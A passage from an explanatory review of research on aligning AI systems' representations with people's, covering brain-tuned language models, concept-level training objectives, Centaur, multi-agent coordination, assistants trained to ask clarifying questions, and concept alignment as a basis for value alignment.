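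The improvement also extended to 16 people in another data set, who had heard a different story. The model did nearly as well on them as one tuned on their own scans. In every case the researchers still had to fit a final layer to each new listener's scans, so only the network's representation transferred.

Some of what the models learn carries over to another recording method. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on fMRI improves predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Since those electrodes don't measure blood oxygen, the tuned models must have learned more than patterns in blood flow. In the earlier BERT experiment, tuning on MEG improved fMRI predictions for some people but not others.

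A bigger worry is that the improvement on speech tasks shrank when Moussa and colleagues brain-tuned larger speech models on the same amount of data. Their small tuned HuBERT came close to an untuned HuBERT with more than three times as many parameters, both on those tasks and in matching activity in the brain's language areas. Brain-tuning may therefore give small models much of what larger ones learn without it.

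A larger model may also need more recordings. The improvement shrank when the researchers used less brain data, and in the later study it was still growing at 16 hours of recordings per person. But the largest text model that Merlin and Toneva tuned is far smaller than those behind current assistants, and their results already include settings where the model did better without brain tuning.

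## How can a language model be trained on meanings and not wordings?

Brain recordings are expensive, so some researchers look for a training signal about meaning in text itself. They argue that next-token prediction counts only one word as correct. If a text says "mom", a model that predicted "mother" gets no more credit than one that predicted an unrelated word. They propose a concept-level objective, which rewards a model for the right meaning whichever word it predicts.

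### Mom, mother, plumber

Suppose a text reads "On Sundays I always phone my mom", and two models have to predict the last word.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "mom" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "mother" | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "plumber" | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Probability of all other words | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Next-token loss | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Summed loss | 0.36 | 1.90 |
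| Averaged loss | 1.41 | 2.65 |

The next-token loss depends only on the probability of "mom", so it can't tell the models apart. The summed loss first adds up the probabilities of every word in a set $S$ of equivalents, here "mom" and "mother":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = -\log \sum_{s \in S} p(s \mid x_{<t})$$

The summed loss is much lower for model A, which gives more probability to words for the right person. The next-token loss pushes each wrong word down in proportion to its probability, so it pushes model A's "mother" down twelve times as hard as "plumber", but the summed loss pushes "mother" up along with "mom".

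The complaint is fair for a single sentence but weaker across a whole training set. Many people write "mother" in sentences like this and hardly anyone writes "plumber". The next-token loss across these sentences is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people use each word, so with enough text the model learns that "mother" fits. It also learns who says "mom" and who says "mother", a distinction the summed loss ignores. The best argument for a concept-level objective is that it might need less text to teach the model which words fit, or might give it better-organised representations.

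### Adding or averaging

The "mom" example comes from *Beyond Tokens*, by Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-3-8B further on YouTube comments, abstracts of scientific papers and summaries of *New York Times* articles, using about 8,000 sentences at a time. For each noun, they either looked up alternatives in WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by people, or asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for words that suited the sentence. Some sets of alternatives held synonyms and others held broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". They used "synonym" loosely, listing "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms for "cake".

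In some versions, they made extra copies of each sentence with the alternative nouns and kept the ordinary next-token loss. In others, they changed the loss. The formula in the paper averages logarithms where the summed loss adds probabilities. Written as a quantity to minimise, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \log p(s \mid x_{<t})$$

The summed loss would be zero if the model were certain of "mother". But the averaged loss is lowest when the model gives "mom" and "mother" 0.5 each, so it would push model A's "mother" *down* from 0.60. A model trained on the averaged loss learns to use every word in a set equally often, including words that people rarely choose.

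That may be why the new loss made ordinary prediction so much worse. Researchers often measure prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On a mixture of the three sources, models trained on synonyms with the new loss had a perplexity of 2,717, against 123 for the next-token baseline. With broader terms, perplexity was 228 to 244, against 63 for the baseline. The best model trained on copied sentences reached 56, but it used the ordinary loss, so its advantage came from the altered text. Several pairs of models with different word sets have identical perplexities to four decimal places, which suggests a mistake in the results.

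Iyer and colleagues report that concept models beat the baselines on all seven benchmarks they tried. But on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a next-token baseline scored highest, at 87.2%, against 85.5% for the best concept model. The comparison also included 32 concept models and only eight next-token baselines with extra training, so the concept models had more chances to produce a high score. None of these tests compares a model's similarities with people's similarity judgments.

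### Synonyms from the model itself

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, used the summed loss and made that comparison. They searched web texts for nouns, verbs and adjectives that were single tokens, such as "placed" in "this sticker can be placed here". For each word, they collected the model's 100 most probable tokens for that position. They kept up to ten that were the same part of speech as the original word and had a similar representation in that sentence, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. For "placed", a set might include "attached" and "positioned". In another version, an instruction-tuned model picked the synonyms from the same 100 candidates.

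They then trained nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 8,000 texts of at most 256 tokens. Nouns, verbs and adjectives were trained with a mixture of the two losses, $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}$, and all other tokens with the next-token loss alone. They tested the models on nine collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table shows the models' correlations with those ratings, averaged over the nine models and multiplied by 100, for sets built from representations and λ = 1. The last column shows the scores after further training of a different kind.

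| Extra training | Match with human ratings | After contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 80.1 |
| Next-token loss | 50.3 | 79.8 |
| Summed loss, synonyms | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| Summed loss, random words | 40.3 | 79.9 |

The summed loss improved the match with human ratings by about 1.5 points over next-token training on the same texts, a small gain that all nine models showed. Random sets made the results much worse, so the gain depends on which words are in the sets. Extra weight on nouns, verbs and adjectives doesn't explain it either. Giving these words five times their usual weight in the next-token loss made the models better at predicting them but worse at matching human ratings.

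The method worked about as well with only one set of synonyms per text, or with only a quarter of the texts. A model can hardly learn the synonyms of English from so few examples, and this one had supplied most of the information itself, so the training more likely brings out similarities that the model already represents. The summed loss pulls the representation of the preceding text towards the output vectors of all the synonyms at once. The representations of sentences that lead to "placed" and those that lead to "attached" should therefore end up closer together.

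Results on standard tasks were mixed. The concept models did slightly better on tests of scientific and factual knowledge, and no better on tests of common sense. Their perplexity over all tokens was one or two points worse than for models trained on the same texts with the next-token loss.

Contrastive fine-tuning then removed the differences, including the damage from random words. It pulls a sentence's embedding towards that of a sentence that logically follows from it and away from that of one that contradicts it. The 50,000 examples came from SNLI and the similar MNLI collection, for which people wrote sentences and judged how they were related. Only this step of the experiment trains on people's judgments about meaning, and it raises the score by about 30 points. The gain can't all be attributed to those judgments, because contrastive training also works directly on sentence embeddings.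 Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani describe the improvement from their own method as a "byproduct" of a changed prediction task.

### Predicting a vector

A model can also learn to predict a representation of what comes next. In Next Implicit Token Prediction, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, keep the usual loss and add a second target, which they take from one of the model's own early layers. About a fifth of the way through the network, the vector for "bank" already reflects whether the text is about rivers or money. The model's last layer has to predict that vector before the word arrives:

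$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(P(h_t),\, z_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the last layer's activity at position $t$, $P$ is a small added network, and $z_{t+1}$ is the early-layer vector for the next token. Training treats $z_{t+1}$ as fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by making its target easier to predict.

Under the next-token loss alone, the last layer's vectors came to point in increasingly similar directions and used fewer dimensions. The researchers wanted to prevent this, and the new term reduced both problems. The next table gives average scores on five benchmarks for a model with 3 billion parameters.

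| What the researchers added to the next-token loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.1 |
| Predict the next token's early-layer vector | 23.6 |
| Predict the next token's late-layer vector | 22.2 |
| Match the current token's early-layer vector | 18.8 |
| Push different tokens' vectors apart | 20.8 |

So spreading the vectors out isn't enough without looking ahead. The largest model, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 42.9 over 13 benchmarks, up from 40.3, and training it took about 2% more computation.

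Another test of the 3-billion-parameter model is the most relevant to human-likeness. Adding the new term raised the model's score from 35.7 to 38.6 on nine collections of sentence ratings, most of them also used in the previous experiment. Its next-token loss on a separate collection of text was 2.006 with or without the term. Two models can therefore predict equally well but arrange meanings differently, as the algebra in an earlier section implied.

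The target may contain less information about the particular next word than you'd expect from its name. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the predicted and actual vectors had a cosine of about 0.96 by the end of training. But the model's next-token loss was 1.84, which means it typically gave the right word a probability of about 0.16. If it can predict the vector that closely while giving the right word such a low probability, the vectors of the plausible words must be very similar.

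Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, chose a target with more outside information. Their method needs two versions of the same content, such as an English description of a search pattern and the code for that pattern. The model encodes each version without seeing the other, and an added loss rewards it for predicting the code's embedding from the description's. (This is another joint-embedding method, like the JEPA in an earlier section.)

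In one test, a model with about a billion parameters had to write search patterns from descriptions. It got 52% exactly right after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with the added loss, although the next-token loss was nearly the same. Ordinary fine-tuning alone had not brought the two embeddings closer. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for the baseline and then tried 20 further settings for the new term. They also trained a model on groups of five paraphrases, where it learned to predict each paraphrase from the one before, and it later did better at classifying reviews.

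The method needs two versions of each text, but most text comes with only one. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, calls this the method's main limitation. Bringing the two versions together doesn't guarantee good answers either. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) address this problem in *ER-JEPA* by also storing training pairs and replaying them later, which improves results on four data sets.

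### Hot soup, cold soup

A model trained to predict a single vector can end up predicting an average of different meanings, a risk that predicting words doesn't carry. Dinh and Vo (2026) point out in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* that a text often has several good continuations with quite different meanings. Suppose "hot" and "cold" are equally likely to follow "The soup was too", and are represented by 1 and −1 on a line. A model that always predicts "hot" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. If it predicts 0, the error is always 1, so the best prediction is a point halfway between the two words that means neither.

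The model can reduce its error further, to zero, by moving "hot" and "cold" to the same point, but then it can no longer tell them apart. In Dinh and Vo's experiment, a text encoder trained only to predict vectors failed in this way on each of five samples of 100,000 sentences. A comparable image model did not, because the surroundings of a hidden patch usually leave less doubt about its contents.

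LLM-JEPA and NITP both keep the next-token loss, which a model can't do well on without distinguishing "hot" from "cold". The vision models that learned from odd-one-out judgments needed a similar safeguard. When the goal is human-like representations, keeping the ordinary loss protects distinctions that people make but the new target doesn't capture.

### Where do people come in?

All these models learn from text that people wrote, but the narrower question for representational alignment is whether the training target records people's judgments about which meanings are alike.

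| Objective | Source of the target | Human judgments of likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues, dictionary version | WordNet | Yes, from the people who compiled it |
| Iyer and colleagues, prompted version | An instruction-tuned Llama | None collected for the target |
| Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani | The model's own predictions, filtered | Only spot checks of the sets |
| NITP | The model's own early layers | None |
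| LLM-JEPA | Paired texts | Only in what counts as a pair |

One reason for using a model is that it gives a probability for every word at once, without a survey of people. Psychologists have long asked people to fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence, and the answers would show directly how often people choose "mom" over "mother". But Oh and Linzen note that measuring the difference in probability between two unlikely words, such as "banana" and "cassowary" after "I purchased a", could take answers from many millions of people.

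A model's own predictions can help it organise what it already represents, but they can't correct it where it differs from people, because the target contains the same error. If a model treats "nurse" and "woman" as interchangeable, training on the summed loss will make it do so more consistently. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani warn about stereotypes of this kind and suggest that sets of words annotated by people might be more reliable. Training on a self-generated target may bring a model closer to human similarity ratings, but it doesn't ensure that the model will keep becoming more like people.

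### Centaur

Centaur, a model from a team led by Marcel Binz at the research centre Helmholtz Munich, learns from human data. The team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The experiments range from risk-taking and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the model in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, and *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

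The researchers turned each experiment into plain text that describes the task and records what the person did, trial by trial. A transcript might say that a player chose the left-hand slot machine, won four points, and then chose the right-hand one. Predicting the word "right" here means predicting the player's choice. The correct answer is whatever the person did, even if another choice would have won more points. Centaur could therefore learn to predict human behaviour from these transcripts without a new kind of loss.

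Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalized to familiar tasks with a new cover story or a changed structure, and to some entirely new kinds of task. After fine-tuning, the model's internal activity corresponded more closely to human brain activity, although the training had used no brain recordings. This closer match was a by-product, whereas the brain-tuned models in the previous section were trained to match brain activity. Unlike the other by-products in this section, it came from training on what people did.

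That makes Centaur the most interesting case here for representational alignment, but it is unclear what produced the improvement. Learning to follow a game closely and keep track of wins and losses might make a model's activity more brain-like, even if the choices it learns from aren't human. One way to test this would be to train a model on the same games with the choices of an ideal player. If its activity matched the brain just as well, the improvement would not depend on the choices being human.

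*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating a model's reproduction of human behaviour as a sign that it shares the mechanisms of human thought. This is the earlier problem of the two clocks, and better prediction of brain activity only partly answers it. The paper also argues that researchers need to examine the training data closely before interpreting a fine-tuned model's performance. In a trial-by-trial record, for instance, someone who has chosen the left-hand machine nine times in a row will probably choose it again, and a model can learn that pattern without learning why the person prefers that machine.

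Binz had already said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community", as Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*. The team made the model freely available for that purpose, which invites criticism but does little to answer the objection about mechanisms. Whalen also reports that most of the original data came from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and that the team planned to quadruple the data and include a wider range of participants. Until a model is trained on that broader data, a close match with "human" choices is mainly a match with the choices of educated people in those countries.

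## Can agents be trained to align with a partner as they interact?

Centaur learned from choices that people had already made, so its predictions could not affect those choices. A live partner can ask a question, misunderstand the answer or adopt the agent's view. Training with such a partner has to reduce δ(vₜ, wₜ), as defined in the first section, while both representations are changing.

The obvious approach is to reward both sides for matching. Suppose that two agents see the same object, which is a dog, a wolf or a sofa. Each produces a number, and both earn a point if the numbers are equal. All three of these codes earn full marks:

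| Code | Dog | Wolf | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private code of one pair | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Private code of another pair | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The empty code carries no information about the object, the same collapse that put "hot" and "cold" at one point in the last section. Also requiring the agents to tell the objects apart rules out the empty code, but there are six ways to assign three numbers to three objects, and all six earn the same reward. If the two pairs in the table swap partners, the new partners never match. Averaged over all six codes, strangers match on one object in three, which is no better than guessing.

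Researchers have tried to prevent such codes by tying the agents' messages to a scene that both partners can see, varying the partner during training, and giving the pair a task they can't complete using a meaningless code.

### Rewards for being understood

Communicative Drive Theory has no published reward function, but *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) tests several candidate reward functions for a similar drive on very simple agents. Two agents move around a circle, and each feels a buzz when it meets the other agent, a fixed object, or the other agent's "shadow", which follows that agent at a set distance. A meeting between the two agents is the only encounter that both of them feel. People who play this game with a computer mouse spend most of their time interacting with each other. The researchers wanted a reward that would produce the same preference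 without telling an agent which buzzes came from its partner.

They started with a drive to understand. Each agent has a small network that forecasts whether a buzz will come next, with confidence $p$, and the agent earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the forecast was right} \\ p^{\,n} & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the confidence is 0.9 and $n$ is 2, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 for a correct forecast and 0.81 for a wrong one. It therefore looks for situations where it is confident but wrong. The other rewards represent a drive to be understood.

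| Reward | What earns it | Did the agents prefer each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Surprises where the agent expected none | Only briefly, early in training |
| Imitation | Repeating the partner's recent pattern of buzzes, or producing one that the partner repeats | Yes |
| Influence and impressionability | A recent rise in how well each agent's behaviour predicts the other's | Yes |
| The same, with a delay before each action takes effect | The same, which now requires anticipating the partner | Yes |

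Curiosity failed because a fixed object can also be surprising. The forecasting network is limited, so an agent can always move around an object in some way that the network gets wrong.

The influence reward uses mutual information, the number of bits that one event reveals about another. Call the agent's own actions "done" and the buzzes it observes while standing still "seen". The reward is then

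$$r = \big[I_{20}(\text{done};\text{seen}) - I_{15}(\text{done};\text{seen})\big] + \big[I_{20}(\text{seen};\text{done}) - I_{15}(\text{seen};\text{done})\big]$$

where $I_{20}$ covers the last 20 short stretches of play and $I_{15}$ only the oldest 15 of them. The first bracket rewards influence, in which the agent acts and then observes a response, and the second rewards impressionability, in which it observes and then responds.

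This reward discourages the empty code. Fernando and colleagues point out that agents rewarded simply for moving alike could earn the maximum by standing still. By contrast, mutual information is zero if nobody moves. But the reward doesn't discourage private codes. If one agent buzzes half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit whether its partner always copies it or always does the opposite. The researchers expect each agent's behaviour to work only with the partner it trained with. They suggest drawing pairs at random from a larger group, which they had not yet tried.

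They also tested whether these rewards help agents complete a task. One agent saw a signal indicating half of the circle and earned points when its partner was in that half. The partner couldn't see the signal and earned nothing for going there. Without the social rewards, the partner didn't cooperate. With them, the first agent learned to guide it to the correct half. Removing impressionability had made no difference to how often the agents met, but it made them less successful at this task. So rewarding a partner for being influenced makes it more useful, but also easier to manipulate.

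These were artificial agents that exchanged buzzes and had no concepts to align. Still, the experiment gives some support to Perszyk's distinction between modelling another mind and wanting to align with it, because rewarding prediction alone didn't make the agents seek each other out.

### Five cards

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tackled the problem of private codes. In their simplest game, two agents must pick the same card out of five without talking. They have seven steps to consider the cards, then each chooses in private. In self-play, the usual way to train such agents, an agent practises with a copy of itself. One pair may settle on "always green" and another on "always purple", so an agent from one pair fails when matched with an agent from the other.

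An earlier remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours and positions separately for each agent during training. A card that one agent sees as green and on the left may look purple and in the middle to its partner, so the rule "always choose green" stops working. This removes the private code but leaves the agents no way to choose among five equally good cards.

People would watch each other's eyes. The new method, MATE, gives each agent a map of what its partner was attending to one step earlier, where "attending" means how much weight the partner's network gives to each part of the picture. It also adds a term to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss:

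$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MATE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MATE}} = -\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{t}\sum_{e} q^{\,j}_t(e)\,\log p^{\,i}_t(e)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $p^{\,i}_t(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention that falls on object $e$ at step $t$, and $q^{\,j}_t(e)$ is a target taken from its partner, $j$. The object the partner attends to now has weight 1, and one it will next attend to in $k$ steps has weight $0.9^k$. The weights are scaled to add up to one. If the partner attends to the green card now and will turn to the purple one in two steps, the targets are 0.55 and 0.45. An agent that puts half its attention on green and a tenth on purple has a loss of 1.41 at that step. Raising its purple share to 0.4 cuts the loss to 0.79, so the agent learns to anticipate where its partner will look.

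Only objects that matter to the task count, so agents gain nothing by looking at the same empty corner. This ties the signal to a scene that any partner can see.

The researchers also used a foraging game, in which two agents must reach the same apple to collect it, and a cooking game, in which only one agent can see the recipe. "Stranger" in the table means an agent from a separate training run. Scores are comparable only within a row.

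| Game | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, stranger | MATE, own partner | MATE, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Perfect | Chance (0.20) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Foraging | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 168 | 104 | 143 | 132 |

In the card game, agents trained with other-play alone scored at chance even with their own partners. Agents trained with an older method, which rewards two agents for having similar attention maps, scored perfectly with their own partners but at chance with strangers, however much weight the researchers gave that reward. They had again learned a private code, since two agents can earn a reward for looking at the same place by agreeing on any place at all.

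MATE also fell to chance with strangers when the researchers removed any one of its three parts (the shuffling, the view of the partner's attention, and the loss that ties attention to objects). This is good evidence that no part is enough alone, at least in a game designed to isolate the problem. The cooking result is less convincing. A rival method that encourages more random behaviour during training scored 125 with strangers, with a standard error of 14, so MATE's seven-point lead could be noise. Self-play agents also scored higher with the partners they had trained with than MATE agents did with anyone.

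The unfamiliar partners were still similar to the agents, with the same design and training and only a different random starting point. Each agent also received part of its partner's internal state directly, which a person can't send. An eye tracker might provide a substitute, but Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners and leave open whether the signal would be useful to people.

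### Do two chatbots fall into step?

Language models already share a language, so they don't need to invent a code. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the models' internal states also become related when they talk to each other. The study measures this synchrony without training the models.

Pairs of models played characters with different goals. In one scenario, Gwen wanted to sell a television for more than $400 and Oliver wanted to buy it for less than $450. At each turn the researchers recorded both models' internal activity just before they replied, and fitted a regression that predicted one model's state from the other's at the preceding step of the conversation. They did this for every layer $l$ of model A and every layer $m$ of model B. The synchrony score is

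$$\text{Sync}(A\to B) = \frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{l=1}^{L_A}\max\Big(0,\ \max_{m} R^2(l\to m)\Big)$$

where $L_A$ is the number of layers in A. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in B's state that the regression predicts in conversations it hasn't seen, and it is negative when the regression does worse than always guessing the average. If A had three layers with best scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the total would be (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.13. The final score averages both directions.

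Two models might score well on synchrony merely because they read the same conversation. In one control, a model read the dialogue without having to reply, and synchrony fell substantially. However, this model had no instruction to write anything, so its state lacked whatever a model computes when it prepares a reply. The drop may reflect that missing preparation rather than a lack of engagement with a partner. In another control, the researchers paired each state with one from a later turn. Synchrony again fell sharply, so a constant similarity between the models or their characters can't account for the score.

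Pairs with more synchrony also did better at their social tasks, as judged by another language model. Across 21 pairs built from six models, the correlations were 0.88 to 0.99 within each of the three groupings by model family. But newer models tend to be better at everything. Controlling for how well the models follow instructions lowered the correlation among Llama models from 0.99 to 0.27, while the correlations for the other two groupings fell only to 0.71 and 0.81. The Llama group has just six pairs, so 0.27 could easily be chance.

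Zhang and colleagues suggest that synchrony could one day guide training objectives, but they haven't shown that raising it would improve a conversation. It would also be an odd target for representational alignment because, like an encoding model, it is unaffected by any difference that a regression can undo. Two models could be in perfect synchrony even if one represents a wolf as more like a dog and the other represents it as more like a sofa.

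### What matters to the person holding the mug

When the partner is a person, the system has to infer their representation from their answers. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *SIRL* for a robot arm that carries a mug across a table. What someone wants from the robot changes from day to day. It should carry a favourite mug low in case the mug falls, but stay high when the kitchen is full of smoke. The features behind these wishes, such as height above the table and distance from a laptop, stay the same, so the researchers taught the robot the features first and the wishes afterwards.

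In the first stage, a person watches three movements and picks the two that are most alike. For a similar pair $a, b$ and an odd one out $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \max\big(0,\ d_{ab} - d_{ac} + \alpha\big) + \max\big(0,\ d_{ab} - d_{bc} + \alpha\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two movements' embeddings and $\alpha$ is a margin. DreamSim's loss has the same form, but with one reference picture, whereas here either member of the pair can serve as the reference. In the second stage, the person says which of two movements they prefer, and the robot learns a reward $R$ from the embeddings $\phi$, using the same softmax function as the odd-one-out loss:

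$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{R(\phi(a))}}{e^{R(\phi(a))} + e^{R(\phi(b))}}$$

In simulation, the researchers knew which four features mattered. With 1,000 answers to similarity questions, the method beat several alternatives, including learning the features from preferences, but with 100 answers it did no better on the robot arm than an untrained network.

They then recruited ten people, who each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions, and pooled the similarity answers to train one representation. It predicted the two features in this study about twice as well as a random representation. Rewards learned from it also predicted people's remaining preferences better (p = 0.02). The advantage held when the researchers left out each person's similarity answers in turn and tested the representation on that person's preferences (p = 0.04).

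This study provides evidence from human participants that learning someone's representation first can make it easier to learn what they want. But the study was small, the effect was much smaller than in simulation, and most participants had technical backgrounds. Bobu and colleagues also told participants which two features to consider, and admit that they "almost 'engineered'" the representation they then recovered. Some participants found it hard to say which movements were alike when both features changed at once. The robot asks questions but treats the person's representation as fixed, so the method does not depend on the person learning from the robot.

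### Questions worth asking

Ordinary preference training tends to score a chatbot's next reply, which gives it little reason to ask what the user means. A question doesn't complete the task, so it can score worse than a confident guess. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored each reply by what happened later. A second language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reply $m$ earned the average score of those continuations:

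$$R(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J\,\big]$$

$S$ measures how well the final result matches a reference solution, $N$ is the length of the conversation in tokens, and $J$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. The original model wrongly assumed that the user also wanted common words removed. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its program passed every test.

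The researchers tested this on 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people took 10.4% less time. On a separate set of questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. However, it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained of having to repeat information.

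Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, chose a reward that leaves less to a judge's taste. They took a long description of a photograph, hid $k$ of its details, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own version, $y$. Its reward was the share of hidden details that $y$ contained:

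$$u(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i(y)$$

where $\chi_i$ is 1 if detail $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. With patient simulated users, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, the figures were 15% before training and 14% after, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions and not to guess better.

In the test with people, 76 participants played 456 rounds, trying to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph. They could stop answering questions whenever they liked.

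| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description to reference text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, generated image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |

People answered fewer but longer questions and came closer to matching the photograph. The similarity scores came from a network's embeddings, so they don't show whether people were more satisfied.

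Pranav M R and colleagues describe this as learning to establish common ground, the shared understanding that a conversation needs. That description only partly fits, because participants could see the photograph throughout, so their goal was fixed and the assistant only had to discover it. In the earlier notation, the reward improves $\hat{w}_t$, the estimate of what the person has in mind, but does not directly require anything of $v_t$. A harder test would involve someone who asks for a picture of a city and realises halfway through that they want a village.

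### Practising with the wrong partner

Both assistants practised on simulated users, which brings back a milder form of the private-code problem, because an assistant can learn habits that suit only its practice partner. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. The reward was the average score from two judge models, which were given the user's hidden goal. One simulated user was an ordinary chatbot told to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100.

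| Simulated user in the test | Assistant trained with the role-player | Assistant trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, new to both | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistants look equally good with the role-player, and the difference between them appears only with a different partner. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58%. A larger role-player model brought no significant improvement, but a larger fine-tuned user did help. Role-players tend to be cooperative and well organised, while real people withhold information, rephrase things confusingly and lose patience.

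This result is in tension with the two previous studies, which both used prompted role-players and found benefits for people. The studies differ in their models, tasks and rewards. One plausible explanation is that hidden details and reference solutions give the assistant a target that doesn't depend on how the simulated user talks, while a judge's overall impression leaves more room for habits that please one partner. Nobody has yet compared the rewards with everything else held constant.

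*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulated users fine-tuned on human messages sound natural but are very poor at pursuing their assigned goal, and uses reinforcement learning to correct this. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to simulating a partner whose mind changes, by giving its simulated user beliefs and goals that evolve during the conversation, partly in response to the assistant. A teacher model has access to this hidden state when it writes example replies, and a student model learns from those replies without access to it.

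Even there, the partner whose mind changes is simulated, and the student learns to respond to that partner, not to share its representation. The studies with people measured satisfaction, preferences or the finished product. Researchers could test whether a person and an assistant come to represent things more similarly by giving both the same odd-one-out questions before and after they work together. They would also need to record whose answers had changed.

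## Would shared representations make AI safer?

The main argument that representational alignment would make AI safer is that people state wishes and rules in terms of their own concepts, so a system that groups things differently can follow their words and still do something they never wanted. For example, a household robot asked to throw out the rubbish could throw out a child's cardboard castle if it classes the castle as rubbish rather than as a toy. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

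### Alice and the bakery

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), works out the argument in the setting of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. In one example, Alice is looking for coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building, and Alice doesn't realise that she can walk through it. She goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes that she knows the way through concludes that she prefers it to the bakery.

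The standard method infers a reward function $R$ from a person's behaviour $\zeta$, on the assumption that the person plans with an accurate map $T$ of what leads to what. Rane and colleagues infer the person's own simplified map, $\tilde{T}$, at the same time:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, T)\,P(R) \qquad\qquad P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

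Suppose we watch Alice three times. The first two times, she would have to walk through the building to reach the bakery, and she buys fast food. The third time, the courtyard is open to the street, and she goes to the bakery. Assume she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places.

| Alice prefers | She knows about the building | Probability of what we saw |
|---|---|---|
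| Bakery | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.900 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.100 |

The standard method uses only the "yes" rows, so it gives the bakery a 10% chance of being her favourite. If all four rows start out equally likely, the joint method gives it an 83% chance.

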